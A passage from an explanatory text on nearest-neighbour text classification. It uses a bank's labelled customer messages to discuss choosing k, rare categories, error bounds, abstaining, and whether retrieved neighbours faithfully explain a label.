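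By the same calculation, adding neighbours makes the vote less accurate when each neighbour is more likely to be wrong than right. If each is right with probability 0.4, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%. A larger *k* therefore strengthens the neighbourhood's tendency, whether right or wrong. A wrong tendency arises when the encoder groups messages by topic but the label depends on mood.

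The neighbours are not independent either. If five customers copied the same complaint from a website and one clerk labelled all five, the five rows amount to a single judgement. Their majority is then right 70% of the time, rather than the 83.7% expected from five independent labels. Encoder errors have the same effect, since whatever drew one irrelevant message into the neighbourhood probably drew in others like it.

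A larger *k* also brings in messages from farther away, which may belong to a different part of the memory. Seldin (2025) notes in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* that consulting every row always gives the most common label, whatever the new message is.

Chen and Shah make this trade-off precise for two labels. They treat the vote as an estimate of the probability of a label at the new point, and work out the conditions that keep its error below ε. To average out noisy labels, *k* must be at least proportional to 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many neighbours. But all *k* neighbours must also lie within some critical distance, which is short where label probabilities change quickly. Adding rows to the memory puts more of them within that distance, which allows a larger *k*. Chen and Shah concede that the quantities in such results are hard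 to estimate for a real dataset, so the theory explains the trade-off but does not provide a value of *k* for the bank.

### Rare categories

Rare categories are the first to be outvoted as *k* grows. If the bank's memory holds only three reports of stolen cards, a vote between "stolen card" and "other" with *k* = 7 goes to "other" by at least four to three, even if those three reports are the closest rows. A milder shortage tends to have the same effect, because a common category has more rows everywhere, including near messages that don't belong to it. Narnoli and Surdeanu saw their nearest-neighbour classifier favour the label "offensive" on a collection of prompts where most examples had that label, and suspected that the imbalance was the cause.

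A large source of data can swamp a small one in the same way. Bhardwaj, Li and colleagues (*kNN-CM*, 2023) tested a classifier on CB, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The classifier had been trained on a different dataset for the same task. Its accuracy was 75.0% with a memory of CB examples. Accuracy fell to 60.7% when they added the original training data to the memory, which by their account left CB with about 0.15% of the rows.

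Fix and Hodges's original rule corrects for unequal class sizes by dividing each class's votes by the size of that class. Suppose the memory holds 900 ordinary messages and 100 reports of stolen cards, and the seven nearest neighbours are five ordinary messages and two stolen-card reports. A plain majority vote gives "ordinary", but 2/100 is greater than 5/900, so the corrected vote gives "stolen card". The correction treats the two classes as equally common among new messages, which they aren't, so it finds more of the stolen-card reports but also raises more false alarms.

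In 2005 Songbo Tan proposed a milder correction, the neighbour-weighted method, which *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025) lists for unbalanced collections. It multiplies each vote by a weight that is smaller for larger classes, and an adjustable exponent controls how quickly the weight falls with class size. If the weight falls with the square root of class size, an ordinary message here counts a third as much as a "stolen card" message, and "stolen card" wins by 2 to 1.67.

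The share of the vote needed to act on a label depends on what the mistakes cost. Seldin gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3 million Danish kroner, where calling the fire brigade costs 2,000. Calling is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a fire exceeds about 1 in 1,500. A vote among seven neighbours can't estimate a chance that small, because its lowest share above zero is one in seven. A bank this worried about stolen cards should pass a customer's message to a clerk if even one of the message's neighbours is labelled as a stolen card.

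### The Cover–Hart bound

Even a single neighbour comes with a guarantee. Let R* be the best possible error, which is the error of a classifier that knows the true probability of each label at every point and always picks the likelier one. It is above zero whenever clerks sometimes give similar messages different labels. Cover and Hart showed that with two classes, as the number of stored examples grows without limit, the error R₁ of the nearest-neighbour rule satisfies

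R* ≤ R₁ ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

If the best possible error is 5%, the nearest neighbour is wrong at most 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time.

With enough rows, the nearest neighbour is so close to the new message that both have practically the same chance of each label. Let r be the probability of the less likely label at that point. The best classifier is wrong with probability r. The neighbour's label is wrong when exactly one of the two messages has the less likely label, which has probability 2r(1 − r). The average of this over all messages can't exceed 2R*(1 − R*), where R* is the average of r, because the curve r(1 − r) bends downwards.

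Cover and Hart assumed that the stored examples and the new one are independent draws from the same source, and that the density of the points and the label probabilities are continuous almost everywhere. Devroye proved the inequality without the continuity assumptions, but the other conditions remain. A bank meets them only roughly, because it has a finite number of stored examples and its messages arrive in waves after an outage or a change in fees.

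The guarantee gets tighter with more neighbours. Devroye's *On the Asymptotic Probability of Error in Nonparametric Discrimination*, also from 1981, gives a bound for odd *k* of at least 5. If the best possible error is 5%, the bound is 8.7% for five neighbours and 5.5% for twenty-five. This again assumes unlimited data, in which case all twenty-five neighbours are arbitrarily close to the new message and a larger *k* does no harm.

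### The best error an embedding allows

When the memory stores embeddings, R* is the best error possible from the embeddings, which may be higher than the best error possible from the texts. Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* that a fixed transformation of the data can raise the best possible error but never lower it.

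Suppose a perfect reader of the bank's messages would be wrong 5% of the time. Now suppose the encoder gives identical vectors to complaints and questions in a fifth of the mail, where the two are equally common. Any rule that sees only the vectors is wrong half the time there, so the best possible error rises to

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%

The Cover–Hart limit for one neighbour rises from 9.5% to 24.1%. No choice of *k* or weights, and no number of additional rows, can bring the error below 14%, because no rule can separate two identical vectors. Real encoders seldom give different texts identical vectors, but when they place a sentence and its negation very close together, the vote would need a great many labelled rows in that small region to tell them apart.

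Rimanic and colleagues bound the amount by which the error of the vote exceeds the best error possible from the original data. Apart from constant factors, the bound is

1/√k + L · (k/n)^(1/d) + ℓ^(1/4)

where n is the number of rows and d the number of dimensions. L measures how quickly a label predictor built on the embedding can change from point to point, and ℓ how far that predictor is from the true label probabilities. More neighbours shrink 1/√k but enlarge k/n, which is the familiar trade-off, and neither more neighbours nor more rows affect ℓ.

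The formula is useful for comparing encoders, but not for calculating an actual error rate. With 768 dimensions and ten neighbours, (k/n)^(1/d) is 0.991 for 10,000 rows and 0.988 for 100,000. Rimanic and colleagues tested thirty transformations on six datasets. They found that nearest-neighbour accuracy differed greatly between some transformations with the same number of dimensions, and between some on which a linear classifier performed equally well. Their analysis suggests that when a linear classifier fits equally well on two encoders, the one that needs smaller classifier weights will probably work better with a nearest-neighbour vote.

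The Cover–Hart inequality also gives a lower bound on the best possible error. If a single neighbour is wrong 9.5% of the time and the memory is large enough for the limit to apply, the best possible error from those embeddings is at least 5%. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) uses nearest-neighbour error on pretrained embeddings in this way to estimate, before anyone trains a model, whether a target accuracy is achievable. On a small memory, the estimate of the best possible error tends to be too high because the neighbours are farther away than they would be in the limit.

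### Choosing k on held-out messages

The bank can't choose *k* by classifying the messages already in the memory. As Seldin explains, *k* = 1 would always win with no errors at all, since every stored message is its own nearest neighbour. The procedure is instead:

1. Divide the labelled messages into a memory, a validation set and a test set.
2. For each validation message, sort the memory by distance once and read off the vote for every *k* under consideration.
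3. Pick the *k* with the lowest validation error, or the lowest cost if some mistakes are worse than others.
4. Measure the error of that *k* on the test set, once.

The test set is necessary because the winning *k* may have a low validation error partly by luck. Seldin adds that if the bank compares several methods on the test set and keeps the best, it needs fresh messages to measure how well that method performs. The same applies to choosing the encoder, the weights and the temperature.

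A random split works if the messages don't change much over time. If they do, the bank should keep the older messages in the memory and validate on the newer ones, which is closer to how it will use the classifier. It should also keep copies of the same message on one side of the split, because a validation message is too easy to classify when the memory contains a copy of it.

If labelled messages are scarce, each one can be classified in turn, using all the others as the memory. This takes little compute because the vote needs no training. The test isn't fair if the encoder was trained on those same labels, because it has already learned to place messages with the same label closer together.

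Small differences in accuracy between values of *k* are usually noise. With 200 validation messages and a true error of 10%, the measured error typically varies by about two percentage points either way. When several values do about equally well, the smallest is best for an inspectable memory, because a clerk can read five messages but probably won't read fifty. A small *k* often loses little accuracy. Narnoli and Surdeanu found that accuracy mostly rose from one neighbour to ten and barely changed after that. Other tasks need many more neighbours. Khandelwal and colleagues, for example, used 1,024 to predict a word.

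### When to give no label

The vote always produces a label, even for a message unlike anything in the memory. The idea of refusing to assign one in such cases is old. In the early eleventh century, Alhazen described visual recognition in his *Book of Optics* as matching an object to the most similar remembered one. As Chen and Shah mention, he also allowed for rejecting an object too different from all of them.

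Label consensus and the average distance to the neighbours are both useful here because they reveal different problems. If the bank launches a new savings product, the first messages about it may each have seven distant neighbours that all carry the label "question", so consensus is perfect but the evidence is poor. A message can also have seven very close neighbours that split four to three, perhaps because clerks disagree about that kind of message. *Beyond the Vote* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two measures to study predictions from tables of data.

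The bank can set a threshold for each on its validation messages. Suppose 600 of 1,000 messages have close neighbours, at least six in seven of which agree, and the vote mislabels 18 of these messages and 100 of the other 400. Labelling everything gives an error rate of 11.8%, while sending the 400 to clerks leaves an error rate of 3% on the rest. Whether that is worth the extra work depends on what clerks and mistakes cost, and the bank needs to recheck the thresholds whenever the encoder or *k* changes. The bank could also consult every row within a fixed distance instead of a fixed number of rows, in which case a message with no rows in range gets no label.

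Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, tested whether label agreement adds anything to distance. They used the neighbours to adjust the confidence of a trained classifier, by multiplying its raw scores by

(α/k) Σ exp(−dᵢ/τ) + β(s/k + b)

where s is the number of neighbours with the label that the classifier predicted, and α, β, b and τ are constants fitted on validation data. A factor close to zero makes the label probabilities nearly equal. The predicted label itself stays the same.

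On film reviews, the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy was 4.42 percentage points. Adjusting the confidence using the neighbours' distance reduced the gap to 1.33, and using both distance and labels reduced it to 0.95. On restaurant reviews, which the classifier had not been trained on, the figures were 4.69, 2.23 and 1.45. The labels also improved the order in which the classifier would refuse cases. Ideally, it would refuse every error first, and a score for how far the order falls short of this dropped from 10.60 to 9.36 with distance and to 7.97 with both. These experiments support using both distance and labels, but they adjusted a trained classifier with 32 neighbours, so they don't show how well thresholds would work for a plain vote among seven.

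### Mixing the vote with a trained classifier

A bank with enough labels may already have a trained classifier. It can combine the two sets of label probabilities using an interpolation weight λ between 0 and 1:

p(c) = λ · p_neighbours(c) + (1 − λ) · p_classifier(c)

Khandelwal and colleagues use the same formula to predict next words. The formula affects how a clerk should read the neighbours, because a message can get a label that none of its neighbours has. Suppose the neighbours' weight, λ, is 0.3, all the neighbours are complaints, and the classifier gives "question" a probability of 90%. The mixture gives "question" a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%, so the message is labelled a question.

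In *kNN-CM*, Bhardwaj and colleagues train the classifier first, then store its internal vector for every training text and add a plain vote among the nearest stored vectors, without changing the classifier's weights. The clearest gain was on ANLI, a deliberately difficult collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as Sentence-BERT's training pairs. Test accuracy rose from 41.8% to 44.7%, still not far above the 33% expected from random guessing. On reviews of laptops and restaurants, the gain was less than 0.2 points. The vote helps little when it makes the same mistakes as the classifier, and it often does because it relies on distances between the classifier's own vectors.

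Some of the larger gains are less reliable. Accuracy rose from 56% to 64% on COPA, a test of cause and effect, and from 91.1% to 92.9% on CB. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried 130 combinations of *k* and λ on the validation sets and report these results on the same sets, the mistake Seldin warns against. CB's validation set has 56 examples, so its gain is one more correct answer.

The best settings for ANLI were one to four neighbours and a λ of about 0.99. With four neighbours, each vote is worth about 0.25 and the classifier's whole contribution is about 0.01, so the classifier can only break ties. Someone reading the neighbours would see nearly all the evidence behind the label, although the distances still come from the trained classifier.

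Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried using the neighbours only when the classifier was unsure. They scored its certainty from 0, when it gives all labels the same probability, to 1, when it is certain. With two labels, a 90 to 10 split scores 0.53 and a 95 to 5 split scores 0.71. On ANLI, using the neighbours only for scores up to 0.7 gave about the same accuracy as always using them. This saves some time, since the search added 29 milliseconds to the classifier's 72 on an ordinary processor.

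Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting k-NN for Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models*, use neighbours during training as well. They weight the vote by exp(−d/τ) and find the share p of it that goes to the correct label of each training text. They then multiply the text's training loss by

1 + (1 − p)^γ

where γ is a constant. A text whose neighbours all have the wrong label counts double, so the classifier spends more effort on the cases that similarity gets wrong. The average scores over eight tasks, on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

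| Training examples | Classifier alone | Neighbours added at prediction | Neighbours in training and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.9 | 82.5 | 83.8 |
| 16 per label | 55.5 | 55.8 | 58.9 |
| None | 36.3 | 50.5 | 37.8 |

With all the training data, adding neighbours only at prediction lowered the average score, mainly because the score on one task with 42 labels fell from 72.5 to 67.8. Using neighbours in training helped most when there were few training examples.

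The jump from 36.3 to 50.5 without training needs careful interpretation because the neighbours in that case probably had their correct labels. On one of the eight tasks, sorting questions by type, the score rose from 38.2 to 82.4, close to the 80.0 that a vote over the full labelled training set reached without a classifier. If so, the comparison is between a model with no labelled examples and one with access to thousands. When Li, Chen and colleagues replaced the correct labels with the model's own predictions, in the last column, almost all of the gain disappeared.

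*Label Distribution Learning-Enhanced Dual-KNN for Text Classification* (2025) stores each training text's embedding together with the label probabilities that the classifier gave the text. For a new text, it retrieves some neighbours with similar embeddings and others with similar label probabilities.

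## Reading the neighbours as an explanation, and what they leave unexplained

If three of a message's five neighbours have the label "duplicate charge", a clerk can check the bank's result by counting. A plain majority vote uses only the five labels, so a printout of the five rows shows everything that determined the result after the search found them. This makes the printout a *faithful explanation*, one that reports what determined the prediction. For a weighted vote, the printout must also include the distances, and if the bank corrects for rare categories, the size of each category.

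A neural classifier computes its label from millions of weights, so people usually explain the label *post hoc*, by estimating afterwards what mattered. Influence functions, for example, estimate how much each training example affected a prediction. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Interpretable by Design*, consider this method unfaithful because it gives only an estimate. It is also slow, because the number of steps in its exact form grows with the cube of the number of weights, reaching about 10²⁴ for the smaller BERT.

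### Neighbours that vote and neighbours shown for comparison

If the bank replaced the vote with a trained neural classifier but kept printing the five closest messages next to each label, the printout would look the same. The classifier wouldn't have used those messages, though. They might help a clerk judge whether the label is plausible, but they couldn't show why the classifier chose it. The messages also can't explain a label picked by a language model that is given them as input, because they don't show how the model used them.

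Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures that make the difference precise. *Consistency* is the probability that inputs with the same explanation also get the same label:

consistency at x = P( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) )

Here f(x) is the label, e(x) is the explanation, and x′ is a random input of the kind the classifier receives in practice. If a classifier copies the label of the nearest row and the explanation is that row, consistency is 1, because the row determines the label. If the bank instead displays the nearest row beside a neural classifier's label, consistency may be lower, because two messages can share a nearest row and still get different labels.

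*Sufficiency* is the probability that another input gets the same label if the explanation also applies to it, even if its own explanation is different. For neighbours, this depends on what "applies" means. If a stored message applies only to inputs that have it as their nearest neighbour, the single-neighbour classifier scores 1 again, but a clerk must search the whole memory to confirm that a row is the nearest. If it applies to every input within a fixed distance, a clerk can check that easily, but sufficiency can fall because a new message may be within range of a stored complaint but closer to a stored question, and so be labelled a question.

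A reader can recount the vote from a printout of the neighbours and their labels, but would also need the memory and the encoder to check that the search returned the nearest stored examples.

### Wrapper Boxes: a vote on a trained network's vectors

Su, Li and Lease (2024), in *Wrapper Boxes*, tested whether a nearest-neighbour vote can replace the last step of a neural classifier without losing accuracy. They trained three networks on labelled texts in the usual way. Then they ran every training text through each trained network and averaged its token vectors from the layer just before the output. These averaged vectors and their labels became the memory. A new text got its label from a plain vote among the five nearest stored vectors by Euclidean distance.

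They used two datasets. ToxiGen consists of statements that GPT-3 generated and people rated as toxic or benign, with 6,980 in the memory. The other, e-SNLI, has 549,361 sentence pairs with the same three labels as Sentence-BERT's training pairs. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Network | ToxiGen, network | ToxiGen, vote | e-SNLI, network | e-SNLI, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 80.9 | 81.6 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
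| DeBERTa-large | 82.8 | 83.7 | 91.8 | 91.0 |
| Flan-T5-large | 81.4 | 81.4 | 90.9 | 90.2 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. They agree with Halder and colleagues' finding that using a vote barely lowers the accuracy of a label-trained BERT.

However, two methods with similar accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. The precision and recall that Su and colleagues report for DeBERTa imply that the ToxiGen test set contained 284 toxic statements, of which the network caught 210 and the nearest-neighbour vote caught 194. They also imply that the network wrongly flagged 88 non-toxic statements, while the vote wrongly flagged 63. Moderators who mainly want to catch toxic posts might prefer the network despite its slightly lower accuracy.

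The same figures show why it matters whether a label came from the neighbours' vote. The network labelled 298 of the 940 test statements toxic and the vote labelled 257, so for at least 41 statements the network's label was "toxic" while most of the five neighbours were benign. A moderator who saw those neighbours beside the network's label would have seen evidence against it. Su and colleagues clearly present the neighbours as an explanation of the vote, and don't claim that they explain the network it replaced.

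### Counting many neighbours and showing few

A faithful printout is useful only if somebody can read it. Su and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy, faithfulness and simplicity. If the bank counts fifty neighbours and prints them all, the explanation is complete but few clerks will read it. Printing only five of the fifty makes the explanation easy to read but no longer faithful. If the bank counts only five neighbours and prints them all, the explanation is short and faithful, though the vote may be less accurate.

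Counting only a few neighbours seems to have reduced performance little on the two datasets tested. In early experiments, votes among one, three, five, seven and nine neighbours gave roughly similar results, with or without weights. Choosing how many neighbours to count is harder for tasks that need hundreds of them.

Printing only some of the neighbours can produce an explanation that contradicts the label. In the earlier example of complaints and questions, four of the seven messages closest to the new one were questions and three were complaints, so a vote with *k* = 7 gives "question". But three of the nearest five were complaints, so a clerk who saw only those five would think the vote had been miscounted.

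Su and colleagues suggest printing the closest rows whose majority matches the label. The bank could replace the complaint in fifth place with the question in sixth place, which gives three questions and two complaints. This removes the contradiction, but the clerk now reads a list chosen to agree with the label and cannot tell that most of the five closest rows were complaints. It would be safer to print the full count, "4 to 3", above whatever rows the bank shows.

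Su and colleagues print a single neighbour in their sample explanations, and in some of them the neighbour's label differs from the prediction. They acknowledge that the closest example may be an outlier, and that users who assume such an explanation is faithful may trust a faulty model. They still expect single examples to be useful for building intuition, but they did not test this on users.

### Deleting rows until the label changes

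People often take a list of neighbours to mean that the label depends on those rows. Su and colleagues tested a version of this by looking for a set of training examples whose deletion would change the label. Their procedure for the vote is simple:

1. Rank the whole memory by distance from the new text.
2. Delete the closest row that has the predicted label.
3. Take the vote again among the five nearest rows that remain.
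4. Repeat until the label changes.

This search takes less than a second per text because the vote needs no retraining. It found a working set for every test input on both datasets. With DeBERTa's vectors, the median size was 211 examples on ToxiGen and 77.5 on e-SNLI. An earlier method, designed for logistic regression, found a working set for only about 27% of the ToxiGen statements and fewer than 1% of the e-SNLI pairs.

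With two labels and five neighbours, the prediction changes once three of the nearest five rows have the opposite label. If S rows with the predicted label are closer than the third opposing row, changing the prediction requires deleting S − 2 of them. A median of 211 deletions therefore means that a typical ToxiGen statement had 213 rows with the predicted label closer than the third opposing row. Deleting any 211 of these would change the prediction, so the set the procedure finds is in this case the smallest possible, but one of many of that size.

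The decision often does not depend on the particular neighbours displayed. If the bank deletes "The petrol station billed my card two times", the sixth-closest message takes its place. If that message also reports a duplicate charge, the count stays at three in five and the label does not change. Even if a customer had all five rows deleted, five other rows would in many cases produce the same label.

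Correcting labels is a much more effective way to change a prediction than deleting rows. A corrected row remains one of the five neighbours, so changing three labels is always enough to change the outcome of a plain vote. The predicted label depends on how the clerks labelled this kind of message, and hardly at all on whether these particular five messages are in the file. That is reasonable, but a printout of five rows suggests that the prediction depends on those rows in particular.

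Su and colleagues point out that a large set can be a sign of robustness, since no small group of examples determines the result. But they trained DeBERTa on all the examples, including those they later deleted, and kept its vectors fixed, so the figures show only how the vote responds to deletion.

### What the encoder has already settled

The printout of neighbours shows how the labels of five rows became one label. The main objection to reading it as an explanation is that it doesn't show why the encoder placed those rows close to the new message, which is the hardest part of the process.

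*Wrapper Boxes* contains evidence of how much the encoder determines the prediction. Su and colleagues also tried a simpler classifier on the same vectors. It sorts the training texts into as many clusters as there are labels, gives each cluster its most common label, and assigns a new text to the cluster with the nearest centre. On ToxiGen this came within one percentage point of the original network's accuracy for all three networks. If comparing a text with two averages works about as well as finding its five nearest neighbours, the choice of those five can't matter much, because training on the labels had already separated toxic from benign statements.

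This also makes the neighbours look more convincing than they should. With DeBERTa's vectors, the two clusters matched the labels of 97.8% of the training statements, but the same classifier was right on only about 82% of new ones, because the network had fitted the texts in the memory much more closely than it could fit new ones. A new statement may therefore have neighbours that all have the same label and still be classified wrongly.

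In a more extreme case, they applied the method to four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters without further training. Classifying directly on the averaged vectors could severely reduce accuracy, so they first fitted a logistic regression to the labels and used its output in place of the vectors. With two labels, that output amounts to a single score, so a statement's nearest neighbours are those with the most similar toxicity scores, whatever their subject. These neighbours explain the vote faithfully, but they could be almost useless to a moderator. The vote did much better than the models' own answers, which is not surprising because those answers did not use the training labels.

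Several lines of research try to make this hidden part visible, and they differ a good deal in how much of it they reach.

### Looking for support at every layer

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), Papernot and McDaniel proposed comparing texts or images at every layer of a trained network. They store the vector that each layer produces for each training example, then look up a new input's neighbours at every layer and check whether they support the prediction throughout. A disguised input may have the wrong neighbours at the last layer, but it is harder to disguise an input so that its neighbours are wrong at every layer.

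In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) applied the method to text. They used 75 neighbours per layer and defined a prediction's *conformity* as the share of neighbours that agreed with it. On six tasks, replacing the usual output layer with the neighbours' vote changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points.

They then used conformity to find out which words in the new text had attracted its neighbours. One removes a word, looks up the neighbours again, and measures the change:

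importance of word i = conformity of the full text − conformity without word i

Three of the coffee message's five neighbours are labelled "duplicate charge". If only one of the five has that label without "twice", and all five have it without "coffee", then the importance of "twice" is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and that of "coffee" is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. A clerk can tell from these scores that "twice" drew in the right neighbours and "coffee" the wrong ones, which they could only have guessed from the five rows alone.

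Wallace and colleagues compared this with measuring the change in the network's own confidence. In film reviews averaging 20 words, the conformity method highlighted 3.7 words and the confidence method 5.8, many of them irrelevant. They also built 66 positive examples containing "terribly", in phrases like "terribly impressive", and ranked the words in each from most negative to least. The confidence method gave "terribly" an average rank of 1.7, while the conformity method gave it 7.9.

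The method also exposed shortcuts. In a collection of sentence pairs, annotators asked to write a contradiction had often used words such as "nobody". Whenever "nobody" appeared in a contradicting sentence, the method ranked it as the most important word. A network that relies on this word has learned a habit of the annotators, and printing neighbours wouldn't necessarily reveal this.

The method fails when evidence is redundant, for much the same reason that redundancy made the deletion test need so many rows. If a reviewer expresses enthusiasm in four ways, removing any one of them barely changes the neighbours, so no word appears important.

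This partly answers the objection. It shows which words a particular result depends on, but not what the encoder treats as alike in general. It also makes the neighbours harder to read. A network with five layers produces 375 votes per text, and Wallace and colleagues stored the network's own predictions as the labels, so a reader can't treat them as human judgements.

### Explaining the vote by its features

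Barceló and colleagues criticise the "data perspective" because, when a neighbour has hundreds or thousands of features, a person can't see which ones matter. They propose two ways of explaining the vote by the features of the new item instead.

A *sufficient reason* is a set of an item's features that is enough to determine its label, so any item that matches it on those features gets the same label, whatever its other features are. Suppose a bank describes each payment by three yes/no features: whether the amount is large, whether the recipient is new, and whether the payment goes abroad. The memory holds one payment for each combination of these features, and clerks have labelled a payment as suspicious if it goes abroad and is either large or to a new recipient. A small domestic payment to a known recipient then has two sufficient reasons for being labelled harmless: it is domestic, or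 it is both small and to a known recipient. The first is the better explanation because it uses fewer features.

A *counterfactual explanation* is a small change to the input that would alter its label. In one example from Barceló and colleagues, a single-neighbour classifier recognises a handwritten 4, but changing 13 of the image's 784 pixels changes the label to 9. Those pixels show where the two digits differ, which a reader would have to work out if given only two images side by side.

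For a memory with only two rows, the smallest change has a simple formula. If the new item x lies closer to row a than to row b, which has the other label, the nearest point where the label is about to change is at a distance of

(d(x, b)² − d(x, a)²) / (2 · d(a, b))

With d(x, a) = 0.2, d(x, b) = 0.4 and d(a, b) = 0.5, this gives 0.12. Larger memories require more computation. Barceló and colleagues show that, for straight-line distance and a fixed *k*, the nearest counterfactual can be found in time polynomial in the size of the problem, though the exponent grows with *k*. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard under all the distances they study, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, with *k* = 1, standard solvers found explanations in under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of points.

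Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals answer the objection only when the features are readable, so they don't help much with sentence embeddings as they are. A sufficient reason would be a set of positions in the vector, such as 12, 87 and 410, which mean nothing to a clerk. A counterfactual would be a vector 0.12 away from the original, and there may be no sentence with that embedding.

### Learning what counts as similar

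NN-kNN, a design by Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025), in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, makes the comparison itself part of what the network learns. Each stored case c has weights for the individual features and a reach b, and the network learns both. When a new item arrives, the case becomes active to the degree

s( b − Σ wⱼ · δⱼ )

where δⱼ is the difference between the two items on feature j, wⱼ is the weight of that feature for this case, and s squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Each active case then adds to the score of its own label. Like a limit on distance, the reach can leave a strange message with hardly any active cases.

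When the features are readable, the weights can show which ones matter, which a list of neighbours can't. Ye and colleagues built an artificial task with two features, x and y, in which only x matters when x is below 100 and only y matters otherwise. With one set of weights shared by all cases, NN-kNN was right 76% of the time. With four sets, it was right 92% of the time. One of the learned sets ignored x and another ignored y, so a person could read the rule from the weights.

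For text, Ye and colleagues put NN-kNN on top of a small neural network that turns a film review into 256 numbers. On reviews with five grades of sentiment, training the two together gave an accuracy of 36.8%, compared with 37.6% for the network alone and 35.2% for an ordinary nearest-neighbour vote on the network's vectors. On two grades, every variant scored between 76% and 79%, whereas a comparable network in Wallace and colleagues' experiments reached 87% on the same collection. Ye and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on the test set no longer improved, which probably makes their figures slightly too high.

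The weights can no longer be interpreted here, because each applies to a number without a known meaning. The sample explanations also show that a short list of cases can easily mislead. The review "I loved looking at this movie" was correctly predicted to be "positive". Its most active case was "I loved this film", labelled "very positive", and the second was a negative remark. Neither has the predicted label, so the prediction must have come from cases further down the list. The same is true of another of the three samples. The resemblance between the two enthusiastic reviews is intuitive, as Ye and colleagues say, but it doesn't explain the predicted label. They leave a formal evaluation of interpretability to later work.

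The network also compares each text with only 500 sampled cases. If it draws a new sample each time, the same review can get different explanations.

### Embeddings with readable dimensions

A more direct answer is to build the vector from features that people can understand. One way is to ask a fixed list of yes/no questions about every text and record the answers as ones and zeros. The distance between two texts is then the number of questions on which they differ. Applied to the bank's praise and complaints, this could look as follows:

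| Question | New: The new app is brilliant | Stored: The new app is hopeless | Stored: The branch staff were lovely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it about the app? | yes | yes | no |
| Is it about the branch? | no | no | yes |
| Is the customer pleased? | yes | no | yes |

The new message differs from the complaint about the app on one question and from the praise for the staff on two, so its nearest neighbour is the complaint and it gets the wrong label. An ordinary encoder can make the same mistake, but here a clerk can see that it happened because two questions are about the topic and only one is about mood. Removing the topic questions solves the problem. These vectors also suit the methods of Barceló and colleagues, because a sufficient reason would now consist of questions and answers that anyone can read.

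Real texts need far more than three questions. *LDIR* (2025) puts the usual number at 9,000 to 10,000, which is too many answers for a person to read. It replaces the questions with a smaller set of example texts, called anchors, and each number in the vector measures how related the new text is to one anchor. This makes the vectors shorter, but a moderate relatedness score is more open to interpretation than a yes or no.

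Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, keep the questions and arrange them in four levels, from 213 broad ones to 13,914 narrow ones. They measure reading effort as the number of questions answered yes for both texts. More questions gave better embeddings but more to read, and they consider the third level, with 3,462 questions, the best compromise. To shorten the reading further, they compute the similarity with narrow questions but show a person the broader ones above them. The person then no longer reads the questions used in the comparison, which is the same trade-off as in *Wrapper Boxes*.

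The larger problem is that the answers are predicted from the output of an opaque encoder. Putting thousands of questions to a language model for every text would be expensive, so Oda and colleagues had one answer each question for 100 sample texts, and then trained a small model to predict the answer from an ordinary embedding. If the encoder that produces this embedding hardly distinguishes a sentence from its negation, the predicted answers may not either. The embeddings built from these answers also worked best when a predicted probability of only 0.3 counted as a yes, and they warn that a low threshold can produce answers that people disagree with. In one of their examples, the search query "what level is blood pressure too low" is recorded as likely to be used in academic settings or coursework, which is doubtful at best.

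Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, extract the features from a language model instead of writing questions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector x as a much longer list a, in which almost all the numbers are zero, and to recover x from it:

a = σ(W₁x + b₁)  and  x ≈ W₂a + b₂

Because only a few features can be active at a time, each tends to stand for one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs. Jiang and colleagues ran texts through Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, and kept each feature's highest value in each text. This gave 65,536 values per text, one for each feature, and 61,521 of the features had a description. A language model writes each description from ten phrases that activate the feature and ten that don't.

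A user can then choose which features count, for example by keeping only those whose descriptions concern mood, and search for neighbours on that basis without training anything. In Jiang and colleagues' tests of retrieval by a chosen property, this method matched or outperformed ordinary embeddings. But the descriptions are guesses based on twenty phrases, and some are inaccurate. When two sets of answers differed because one was better organised, a leading feature was described as "Q/A transition points in educational content". Jiang and colleagues rewrote some of the descriptions before relying on them.

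Of these replies, readable dimensions come closest to answering the objection. They replace the question of why two texts are close, which nobody can check, with many smaller questions whose answers a clerk can check by reading the message. Those answers may still be wrong. It is also unclear how much accuracy a vote would lose with readable dimensions, because Oda and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues tested their embeddings on tasks such as clustering and retrieval, not on votes among labelled neighbours.

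## Correcting the memory and testing whether the neighbours help people

A clerk who reads the neighbours behind a wrong label can often find out what went wrong and fix it without training anything. The audit starts with held-out messages that the vote got wrong. For each one, the clerk reads the neighbours and looks for the likeliest cause:

| Cause | What the clerk sees | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
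| Wrong label | Relevant messages with labels the clerk would reject | Relabel the rows |
| Missing kind of case | Distant messages about other problems | Add several labelled examples |
| Duplicate | The same message saved more than once | Delete the extra copies |
| Misleading surface feature | Close messages that share a word but not the problem | Add examples with that word under the right labels |
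| Poor encoder | Irrelevant neighbours, though the memory holds relevant rows | Change the encoder or train it on the labels |

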